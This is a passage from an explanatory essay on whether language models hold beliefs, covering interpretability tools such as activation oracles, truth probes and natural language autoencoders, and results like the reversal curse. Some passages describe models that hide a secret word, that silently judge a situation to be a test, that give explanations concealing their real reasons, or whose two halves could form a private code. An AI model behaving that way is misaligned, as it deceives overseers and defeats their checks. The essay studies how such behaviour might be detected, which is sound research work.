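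The researchers compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 Gemma features. The labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they described different aspects of the feature that made sense together, such as war and business. For another 23%, the label from effects was a more general version of the label from texts. For the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation. For one feature, the texts suggested notable places, organisations and events, while the effects suggested self-reflection and purpose. The researchers compared only labels that had passed both tests, so disagreement may be more common among features in general.

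When a label based on the texts that activate a feature agrees with one based on the words it promotes, the agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems. According to *From Input to Output* (2026), in a model's early layers the words a feature promotes often resemble the words that activate it, so the second label may just repeat the first. In the middle layers, neither the activating texts nor the promoted words reliably show what the feature does when it is active.

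Researchers can also use a feature's effects to label it when they have no text that activates it. Such features are called "dead". Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 dead features, inferred from their effects what they might represent, and generated texts to match. These texts activated 62% of the dead features from the model's main stream of activations, but only 9% of those from its other layers. For many, a single well-chosen word was enough. Fodor had a similar problem with horses that nobody meets, since they never activate anyone's symbol for a horse. Like the researchers, he appealed to what would activate the symbol in other circumstances.

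### "Test" and "This is a test"

Even a well-supported label usually names a concept, and Chalmers's example of "kill humans" and "don't kill humans" shows that knowing which concepts are active isn't enough to know what a model believes. A feature labelled "test" could be active whether the model has judged that a request is a test of its behaviour, has judged that it isn't, or is planning to write a software test. Chalmers adds that a feature for sycophancy, which is active when the model flatters someone, may not represent anything. A person can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, and perhaps a model can too.

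Some features may stand for whole claims. Templeton and colleagues found one that seemed to indicate that a piece of code was unsafe. But a model can't have a separate feature for every claim. A thousand names and two hundred countries already give 200,000 claims about who lives where. The model needs a way to combine concepts, and researchers need a way to see which ones it has combined. The same four concepts may be active together whether a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Carlos in Japan or that Greg lives in Japan and Carlos in Italy.

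Feng and colleagues (2024) designed propositional probes for this problem. They trained one probe to find names that the model was representing and another to find countries. Earlier work had suggested that when a model ties two concepts together, their activations share values in a particular set of directions, the "binding subspace". A third probe therefore compared values in that subspace to match a name, such as Greg, with a country. Together, the probes produced a list of claims, such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

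Feng and colleagues trained these probes on sentences with a fixed template, but the probes also worked when the same facts appeared in short stories or in Spanish. When a misleading instruction in the text led the model to answer wrongly, the probes still recovered what the text had said about the people. This is good evidence that the model had combined the right concepts, not just activated them. It also shows that the combination can be present when the model's answer doesn't reflect it. But the method finds only a few kinds of claims, chosen in advance. A model can also keep track of where a story says Greg lives without taking the story to be true. Researchers try to detect that difference with probes for truth.

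### Reading activations as words

Newer methods produce words or sentences directly. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gives a list of words for any activation in a model's middle layers. The researchers calculate how a small change to the activations at one layer would change the last layer, at the same point in the text and at later points. They average this over a thousand texts, which gives a matrix J. For an activation h, the scores for all the words in the model's vocabulary are

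lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h)),

where W turns the last layer into scores for words, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" converts the scores into probabilities. The words at the top are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say.

This is a use principle, and it comes close to what Stich meant by causal potential, because the average covers what the activation would do in other texts. But the average covers only small changes and only their effects on words. It also gives separate words instead of claims, so "test" could again mean several things.

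The lens can reveal steps in a model's reasoning that never appear in its answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers replaced the part of the activations that pointed towards "spider" with one that pointed towards "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, the replacement produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet and in a larger model, and 54% of the time in a smaller one.

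In another experiment, Sonnet read a passage in Spanish that didn't name the language. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often whatever the model's task was. The researchers then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations.

| Task | Answer before the exchange | Answer after it |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
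| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a passage with a French sentence added switches language | Yes | Yes |

The exchange affected only the tasks that involved naming the language or reasoning about it. To write Spanish, the model must have relied on some other state that carries the same information. That state resembles the stored rules of grammar that Stich called subdoxastic, which people use to speak but can't report. Someone who saw "Spanish" in the lens and concluded that it made the model keep writing in Spanish would be wrong.

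A probe could make this kind of mistake more likely. The researchers recorded a model's typical activations for various concepts and found that the lens's directions accounted for only 6% or 7% of the variation in them. In a task where the model had to think of something and name it, they replaced this small part with another concept's. The new concept then appeared among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they replaced all the rest instead. A probe might read the concept accurately from the larger part, even though that part had little effect on what the model reported.

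### What makes the sentence right?

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle receives the recorded activations in place of some of the words in its prompt, followed by a question in plain English, such as "Is this statement true?" The researchers trained it on about a million examples with known answers, including questions about the instructions the other model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after those whose activations were recorded.

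They then tried the oracle on models that had learned to help a user guess a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined activations. The score is low, but the word never appeared in the text or in the data used to teach the models the secret, so the oracle can't simply have copied it from there.

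*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an activation oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that text. If someone asks whether the model thinks it is being tested, the answer may be based on the oracle's own interpretation of what the model read. The paper also says that current oracles are often vague and sometimes make things up.

Natural language autoencoders can be trained without known answers about what an activation represents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained two copies of a model together. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short text. The other, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards texts that make the rebuilt activation closer to the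 original. On a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect copy, the pairs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

A good score doesn't by itself mean the text is true. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, like the screen in Otto's head that displayed "It's raining" whenever snow fell. If the verbaliser always wrote "rain" for snow and the reconstructor always read "rain" as snow, the score would be just as high. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the text can score well without being readable or meaning what it seems to mean. To keep the text in ordinary English, they first trained both copies on summaries of the texts behind the activations, then penalised the verbaliser for straying too far from its earlier way of writing.

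They also tested whether the model used what the verbaliser's text described. The model had to finish a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and at the end of that line the text suggested that the model was planning to use "rabbit". The researchers changed the text to describe a mouse and cheese, rebuilt the activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then no longer used "rabbit" as its rhyme, and it often ended with "mouse" or "house". So the text had described something that influenced the model's choice, though some of the new lines were odd.

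The texts also contain false details. When a passage mentioned a dynasty, the verbaliser might name a king who wasn't in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring words. This is a serious limitation for finding out what a model believes, because contradictory beliefs, such as "This is a test" and "This is not a test", can have the same theme.

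The researchers used the method to look for cases in which Claude took a situation to be a test without saying so. They say they can't check the results directly, since "the model's underlying beliefs are unobservable". Instead, they checked that the texts mentioned testing more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often in tests rewritten to be more realistic. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) checks the Jacobian lens in a related way, by measuring how well its scores for words about evaluation predict a specially trained model's behaviour.

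These checks make it likely that the method detects something related to tests. To learn more, researchers could adapt the rabbit experiment by changing "This is a test" to "This is not a test" in the text, rebuilding the activation, and seeing whether the model starts to behave as it does when nobody is testing it. If this edit had no effect, but replacing "test" with "birthday party" did, the method would have found only the concept of a test, and the verbaliser would have supplied the rest of the sentence.

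### The same feature in another model

Researchers also want to know whether two models have the same feature. This is hard to establish even for two autoencoders trained on one model. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders of different sizes on the same layer of Claude. The smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven narrower ones, a pattern known as feature splitting. Even autoencoders of the same size can learn different features. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained some on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random numbers that training started from. In one comparison, the autoencoders shared only about 30% of their features.

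In the imaginary layer with two units, for example, an autoencoder that never learned the "bank" direction would describe the activations (2, 2) as "river" and "money", and would copy them just as well. The Jacobian lens doesn't depend on random starting numbers, but it has more word directions than the layer has dimensions, so there are again many ways to divide up an activation. Gurnee and colleagues choose one that uses few words. When researchers say that two models share a feature, the similarity may come partly from the method they used to find it.

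Philosophers argued about a similar problem in the 1990s. Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position in the space of a network's possible activations, and that two people have similar concepts if the positions are similar. Fodor and Lepore asked what makes the axes of one space the same as those of another. We can't match the axes neuron by neuron, because no two brains have the same neurons. If we match them by what they represent, we assume we can already tell when two networks represent the same thing.

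Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered in 2000 that we can ignore the axes and compare the distances between representations within each network. Suppose one network has two units and represents red at (0, 0), orange at (3, 0) and blue at (0, 4). Another has three units and represents them at (1, 1, 1), (1, 4, 1) and (1, 1, 5). The units in one network don't obviously correspond to units in the other, but in both, red is 3 from orange and 4 from blue, and orange is 5 from blue. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to classify colours, varying the number of units and the way they encoded the colours, and found that the distances in different networks were highly correlated.

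This gives a definite answer to Fodor and Lepore's question about the respect in which the networks are similar. It still relies on information, because the researchers choose which points to compare by showing both networks the same colours. It also makes each concept's place depend on all the others, much as holism does. Two networks could have a high overall correlation and still place orange very differently.

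## When does an internal state of a language model count as a belief?

A model can represent the claim that Greg lives in Italy without taking it to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that to have beliefs in the relevant sense, a model needs an internal mark of truth, meaning something in its activations that separates the sentences it treats as true from those it treats as false and helps determine what it writes. They propose four criteria for such a mark. A state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree, and the better a state meets them, the more useful it is to call that state belief-like.

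### Four criteria

*Accuracy* means that the marks are mostly right about things the model should know. A model's beliefs can explain why it answers so many questions well only if most of them are true. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to Donald Davidson's principle of charity, which says that someone interpreting a stranger's language has to start by assuming that the stranger is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, since a model trained on misleading text might reasonably believe falsehoods, but reasonableness is much harder to test.

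*Coherence* means that the marks are consistent with one another. A model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. It should also give the same mark to "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model won't be confident both that it is even and that it is odd.

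*Uniformity* means the same mark works for every subject, so a method developed on claims about cities also works on claims about numbers or job applicants. *Use* means the model relies on the mark. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella on a rainy walk. If researchers change its mark for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, it should recommend something worse, such as a newspaper.

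Accuracy concerns content, because we can't score a mark without knowing which claim it belongs to and whether that claim is true. Coherence and use mainly concern inferential role: how the marks relate to one another and what they cause. (Coherence also relies on content when we have to decide which sentences mean the same thing.) Uniformity concerns the vehicle, and Herrmann and Levinstein admit that their reason for it is practical. A model that tracked truth in a different way for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but researchers wouldn't know where to look for them in a new subject.

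No single criterion is enough. A mark for "most Westerners believe this" would be accurate on almost any list of settled facts, and it would be fairly coherent too. Even all four criteria together are not enough, because they test whether a model takes a sentence to be true without testing whether the sentence means the same to the model as it does to us. Mrs. T's sentence about McKinley would probably have carried a mark of truth, and she could have passed tests with "not" and "and" without knowing what an assassination is.

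### A direction for truth

Researchers look for such a mark by training probes on true and false statements. To build the simplest kind, they average the activations for the true statements and subtract the average for the false ones. The result is a direction, and a new statement's position along it is that statement's truth score.

Early probes were less reliable than their first results suggested. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that labelled statements as true or false very accurately, but their dataset included no negated statements such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

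Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported better results later that year. They found directions in models' activations that separated true from false statements, including in new sets of statements. To test whether a model used these directions, they asked it whether a statement was true while shifting its activations from the "true" side towards the "false" side, or the reverse. The model's answers changed as expected. But the best direction for plain statements about cities differed from the best one for negated statements about cities, which is evidence against a single direction that represents truth.

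In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed that models use both a general truth direction and a second direction that separates true from false in plain statements but runs the opposite way in negated ones. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could mislead a probe.

| Statement | True? | General direction | Second direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | 1 | 2 | 3 |
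| Paris is in Spain | No | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Spain | Yes | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | No | −1 | 2 | 1 |

Training a probe on only the first two statements does not teach it to ignore either direction. If the probe adds the two directions, it misclassifies both negated statements, even though the model tracks the truth of all four.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that a state like this resembles human belief, since we don't seem to have a separate representation of truth that we use for only some sentences. But the second direction may be less strange than it sounds. In the table it has the same value for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", so it indicates whether the claim *without* the "not" is true. A model might well work that out first and then reverse the answer for the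 negated sentence.

### "Not", "and", "or" and "given"

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether failures with negation come from the probes or from the models. They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about six topics, including animals, cities and inventors, and tested them on the negated versions. With Llama-2-7B, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with the version of that model trained to follow instructions. In the more capable models, the choice of probe made little difference.

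This suggests that larger models have a more consistent mark of truth. But Bao and colleagues counted a probe as successful if it did any better than guessing, meaning an AUROC above 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. A probe's failure also doesn't prove that the model lacks a mark of truth, since a probe trained only on plain statements can go wrong as in the table. For Llama-2-7B, there is other evidence that the problem lay in the model, not the probe. When the researchers included negated and compound statements, the model's activations clearly separated true from false on only one topic, translations from Spanish.

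They also trained probes on single statements and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". With Llama-3.1-8B, all the probes beat chance on both, though on three topics they did worse with "or". This doesn't show that the model distinguishes the two words. Imagine a probe that ignores them and just counts how many of the two statements are true:

| True statements in the pair | Probe's score | With "and" | With "or" |
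|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | True | True |
| One | 1 | False | True |
| Neither | 0 | False | False |

In each of the last two columns, every true sentence scores higher than every false one, so this probe would get a perfect AUROC on both tests. A better test would mix the two kinds of sentence and apply one cut-off to all of them. To pass, the probe would have to score "Paris is in France or Rome is in Spain" above the cut-off and "Paris is in France and Rome is in Spain" below it.

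Entailment is harder to test. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) come closest in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, which uses sentences of the form "Given x, P". They studied 12 models using statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines, and the meanings of words. Their probes gave "true", "false" and "neither" scores that added up to 1. They trained the "neither" category on statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

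They then checked whether a model's scores for x, for P and for "Given x, P" were consistent with one another. In the logic they used, "Given x, P" is true only if P is true, so its "true" score should not be higher than P's. They also checked three similar conditions. In every model and subject, at most 0.21% of pairs met all four conditions exactly. Most came close, though, and the researchers typically had to adjust each score by only about 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for words to make the scores consistent.

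Dies and colleagues call a belief stable to the extent that its probe score stays above a threshold when they precede it with other claims the model doesn't reject. The typical model's average stability was 88% for cities, 71% for medicines and 74% for words. In the city sentences, the added claim usually concerns a different city and gives no reason to doubt the original one. If the score for "Surat is in India" falls when the sentence begins with a fact about Oslo, either the model is reasoning poorly or the probe is mismeasuring its confidence.

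The researchers also compared claims that had similar truth scores but different stability. They challenged the model's answer three times and measured how much its confidence changed. On average, confidence changed more for the less stable claims in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. However, the effect was small, and it was clearly different from zero in the expected direction in only 11 combinations.

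These experiments concern entailment only indirectly. If x entails P, learning x should make a reasoner more confident of P. In a model whose scores met all four conditions, "Given x, P" could never get a higher "true" score than P alone, so the scores couldn't show this increase. A direct test would use premises that bear on the conclusion and check whether the model's confidence rises when it should.

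### Tacit knowledge

"Belief" may be too strong a word for what researchers have found so far. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) suggests that models have *tacit knowledge*, a notion she takes from the philosopher Martin Davies. A system tacitly knows a rule if the rule describes a structure that guides the system's behaviour but isn't written down anywhere in the system.

Davies set three conditions. The system's inputs and outputs must mean something. Inputs with related meanings must lead to their outputs through a shared internal cause. Those inputs must also have something in common that triggers the shared cause. Suppose a network completes both "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" with "Paris". It might have memorised each answer separately, or both might depend on one mechanism. We can't tell which from the answers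 alone, but if we disrupt the mechanism behind one answer and the other changes too, they probably share it.

Davies thought neural networks fail the third condition because they represent a word slightly differently in each context. "Coffee", for example, produces different activations in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the activations need only be similar enough for the network to process them in the same way. She finds the evidence that some language models meet this weaker condition convincing but preliminary.

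She acknowledges that tacit knowledge may still fall short of belief. Like Stich's subdoxastic states, it may be unconscious and have only a narrow use. A shared mechanism for questions about the Eiffel Tower gives the answers a common cause, but it doesn't show how widely the model can use the information.

### Belief and acceptance

Friedman and Duede think that probes can't even distinguish belief from *acceptance*, a notion they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept a claim is to treat it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer, for example, may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. She plans the whole trial around his innocence and avoids saying anything that conflicts with it, but she wouldn't rely on it outside the case.

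Like belief, acceptance guides what people say, occurs in every subject and has to be fairly coherent, so an accepted claim could largely meet Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. According to Friedman and Duede, we tell belief from acceptance by how they respond when circumstances change. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one setting to another, whereas what someone accepts depends on what is at stake. They argue that researchers should therefore begin by studying how models behave as the evidence and practical stakes vary across a wide range of settings, and use internal methods as part of that larger study.

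This criticism is fair for a probe tested on a list of isolated statements. Whether it applies to probes in general is less clear, because researchers could run the same probe while varying the evidence or the stakes. Friedman and Duede reply that designing suitable data would be a research task in itself. If someone designed such data, the remaining disagreement would be about where to start.

### One number behind sixteen answers

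Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, study models' behaviour without looking inside them. They reason that if a model has a degree of belief about something, a single number should be enough to predict the model's answers to many different questions about that thing.

The study tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas. A model had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. It answered 16 separate prompts for each case, estimating how likely something was in three of them and making a decision in the other 13. In one decision prompt, for instance, the model had to recommend a kidney test if the chance of disease was at least a third. In another, it could take a bet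 that would win two points if the patient was ill and lose one otherwise. In a third, missing a sick patient counted as twice as bad as testing a healthy one. Someone who only wants the best result on average should say yes to all three once the chance of disease reaches one third.

In Smolin and Wilder's statistical model, z is the degree of belief, t is the threshold for saying yes, and β is how sharply the language model switches from no to yes:

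odds of saying yes = (odds of z / odds of t)^β.

Suppose t is 1/3 and β is 3. If z is also 1/3, the model outputs yes half the time. If z rises to 0.5, its odds double from 1:2 to 1:1, so the odds of a yes are 2³, or 8:1, a probability of about 89%. If z falls to 0.2, the probability of a yes is about 11%.

The researchers estimated z for a new case from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy generally rose with capability and was much lower for weaker models. For the most capable models, the predictions remained accurate for a way of posing the decision, or a subject area, that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions.

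Wording also affected the weaker models, which often needed a higher z to say yes when the decision was presented as a bet. This effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models for which Smolin and Wilder illustrate the thresholds. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

These results bear on Friedman and Duede's worry because the prompts varied how bad a mistake would be. If a model had merely accepted that a patient was ill, and did so more readily when missing a case would be worse, its answers across the prompts should have been hard to explain with one fixed z. For the strongest models, one z with a changing threshold explained the answers well, as it would for a believer. But the prompts only described the consequences in one-off questions, and a model might behave differently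 in a long task where the consequences are real.

A single z also doesn't measure how firmly a model holds a view. In Li and colleagues' experiments with coin tosses, states that began with the same estimate moved by different amounts after the same new evidence. Two models could therefore match on all 16 answers and still not share a belief, if sharing a belief requires responding alike to new evidence. Predictable answers also don't require a stored belief, since each prompt included the full description of the case and a model could have worked out its view afresh each time.

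### Whose belief is it?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein say that a believer needs both internal representations and stable dispositions to act on them. They think the case for representations is strong, because models' internal states carry information, affect what the models do, and meet the conditions of several other theories of representation. They consider it unsettled whether models have the stable dispositions.

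The best evidence for dispositions comes from programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks. A coding agent divides a job into steps, tests its work and changes its plan when something fails, and it is natural to explain this by what it believes and wants. But a user sets the agent's goals, and the agent often begins each session with no memory of the last. Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious difficulty. If a slight change in wording changes what a model does, it is hard to say what it believed.

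If a language model contradicts itself in different conversations, one possible explanation is that each conversation involves a different believer, whose beliefs may be stable during that conversation. Another is that the model has stable beliefs and sometimes lies about them. The second explanation needs independent evidence of those beliefs, since otherwise any contradiction could count as a lie.

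Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which passage the model had written. Answers given after one passage still helped to predict answers given after another, though usually less well than answers given after the same passage. This is some evidence that part of what we might call a model's belief comes from its training and part belongs to a particular conversation.

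Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss an argument based on the philosopher Grace Helton's view that a state is a belief only if its owner ought to, and therefore can, revise it when faced with strong contrary evidence. A model's weights don't change while people use it, so it may seem unable to revise anything. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can take account of new information within a conversation. On this argument, its current judgements could be beliefs even if the information in its weights could not. That would be a problem for anyone who, like Chalmers, wants to locate a model's standing beliefs in its weights.

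### Lies and welfare

A lie is a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, so tests of honesty in AI presuppose that models have beliefs, as Smolin and Wilder point out. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a company that uses a model to interview job applicants and explain its recommendations. The explanation might mention experience when the model had actually relied on race or gender, and the company would have no good way of knowing this without examining the model's internal reasons.

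Bao and colleagues used a truth probe to filter a model's answers to trivia questions. About 55% of the answers were correct before filtering. The probe kept 80% of all the answers, and 64% of those were correct, so it kept about 29 of every 45 wrong answers. If the probe detects what the model believes, many of these wrong answers may have been honest mistakes. If it detects something else, such as how plausible an answer sounds, some could have been lies. If it responds to acceptance as well as belief, a model that had adopted a false premise only for one conversation could appear sincere.

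The ethical consequences may be larger. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some AI systems can already be better or worse off. Their main examples are language agents, which combine a language model with files that record observations, goals and plans. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a group of these agents in 2023 and placed them in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do there, and used their suggestions.

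Theories that explain belief and desire in terms of behaviour imply that this agent had both. It wanted the party to happen, and it acted in ways that would bring this about if its beliefs were true. Schwitzgebel's view supports this conclusion less clearly, because it also counts conscious feelings among a believer's dispositions. If the agent had no feelings, it was at most a borderline believer. And if desiring something means being disposed to enjoy it, an agent without feelings has no desires.

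Some people think a life goes well when the person living it gets what she wants. On this view, an agent needs little more than desires to have wellbeing. If it wanted a party to succeed, it was better off when the party did. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that wellbeing doesn't require consciousness, and many people will find this the hardest part to accept. They don't claim to have proved that language agents have wellbeing, but they think that even uncertainty about it should change how we treat such systems.

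On one view, an agent's belief is a sentence in its memory file. The file resembles Stich's tiny screen, which displayed everything a person believed but had no effect on her, except that the language model reads the file before making a plan, so deleting a sentence can change what the agent does. But what a sentence means to the agent depends on what the model can do with it. If the model understood "party" no better than Mrs. T understood "assassinated", the file would still contain a sentence about the agent wanting a party, but it would be hard to say what would count as getting one.

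## Can a language model repeat a fact and fail to reason with it?

When asked in 2023, the language model GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Mrs. T similarly could report McKinley's assassination but do almost nothing else with that fact. However, she had forgotten nearly everything connected with the assassination, while GPT-4 still had plenty of information about Tom Cruise.

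### Facts that work in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named a parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it named the child only 33% of the time. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal personal information. That could explain part of the gap but not all of it, because Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming parents than at naming children.

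The researchers invented facts so that they could control what was in the model's training data. One was that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". They trained GPT-3 on thirty wordings of each fact, with the name always before the description for some facts and always after it for others. They then asked about each fact in both orders.

| Order in training | Correct answers, same order | Correct answers, reverse order |
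|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the model was trained only on text that put the name before the description and was then prompted with the description, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

Getting from "A is B" to "B is A" requires no further premise, so a missing premise can't explain the failure. The model hasn't lost the rule either, because GPT-4 reverses a statement correctly when the statement is in its prompt. The model seems to have stored the fact but not to retrieve it when asked the question. The cook who couldn't tell her neighbour how long rice takes had much the same problem.

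The failure also depends on how a model learns. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learns by filling gaps in texts, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues reduced the failure by training models on texts both forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact. But a model trained this way may store the fact twice, so its correct answers are weak evidence that it infers one statement from the other.

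### Two facts and no written steps

Suppose a model has learned that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. To answer where Russ's spouse was born, it must combine the two facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on 693 invented sets of facts like these. For 450 of the sets, the training also included the two-step question and its answer, so that the models could learn to handle such questions. The test used the other 243. The models recalled the separate facts and did well on the two-step questions when they could write out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

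These models had both premises and could combine them in writing. The order in which their layers store the facts doesn't seem to fully explain why their immediate answers failed. A model processes text one layer after another, so it can't retrieve Hay's birthplace until it has identified Hay as Russ's spouse. The retrieval would fail if the layer that stores the birthplace came before the one that stores the marriage. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs should have been in the right order by luck. Balesni and colleagues also trained Llama 3 to learn the marriages in its early layers and the birthplaces in later ones, and its immediate answers stayed close to chance.

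The models did succeed when the two facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. They could also combine a new fact with one from their original training. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often immediately name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. This suggests that a model can reason with a new fact if it already has well-established knowledge to combine it with.

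Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models recalled 97% of single facts but correctly answered only about 1% of questions that required combining two facts, such as when someone's closest friend was born. The researchers then added training texts that combined facts about some of these people. With the best mixture of texts, accuracy on the two-fact questions rose to 76% for those people but stayed at 1% or 2% for people who had never appeared in such texts. The models therefore did not seem to learn a general ability to combine facts, which would have helped with both groups.

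Retrieval can't explain every failure of this kind. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt contained all the premises. It gave three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else. The answer took two steps, and guessing would be right a third of the time. Even models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, didn't reliably beat guessing. They didn't need to recall any facts from their weights, so they must have failed to combine the premises they had just read, because training hadn't yet formed the link needed for that inference.

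More capable models can make such inferences without writing anything down, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the question about the spider's legs. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) found that success depended heavily on what linked the two facts, such as a country or a year, but much less so when the models wrote out their steps. Balesni and colleagues also saw signs that the gap between immediate and written-out answers shrinks as models get larger. The failures of small models in 2026 are therefore a poor guide to what that year's strongest models can do.

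### Right definition, wrong example

GPT-4o once explained correctly what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it acknowledged that the words didn't rhyme. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, use this example to show how a model can pass a test of understanding without understanding the concept.

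Their definition is based on how we test people's understanding of a concept. Let f(x) be 1 if a person or model accepts x as a correct use of the concept and 0 if not, and let f\* be the correct verdicts. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions S such that any person whose f matches f\* on S also matches it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if its f matches f\* on S but not everywhere.

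The researchers used definitions as keystones and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time both at producing an example and at editing one. They scored 0.55 at classifying examples, on a scale where 1 means guessing, so about 27% of those answers were wrong.

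The rhyme case looks like a failure of inference. GPT-4o could state the rule and tell that the words didn't rhyme, yet it didn't use this knowledge when it wrote the line. Stich's Dave failed in much the same way with his umbrella. Other errors could be due to missing premises, for example if a model doesn't know how many syllables a word has.

The definition is also very demanding, because a single mistake outside the keystone counts as potemkin understanding. A poet who knows what a sonnet is may still write a bad line. Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the models' mistakes, but people's error rates on the same tasks would be better evidence.

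They also had models produce examples and then judge them in a separate query. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. Two models that reason in writing before they answer did far better, with o3-mini at 0.03 and DeepSeek-R1 at 0.04. But DeepSeek-R1 still failed 52% of the editing tasks after defining the concept correctly, so a model can judge its own examples consistently and still misapply a concept. The best current models are much more capable than all of these.

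### What an edit to the weights does

Researchers can also change one fact in a trained model by altering its weights directly. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, explain the usual method with the example of making a model say that Apple, rather than Google, developed the browser Chrome. The method treats part of a layer as a lookup table. When the model reads "Chrome", a matrix of weights W turns one list of activations, k, into another, v, which carries the information about Google:

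W k = v.

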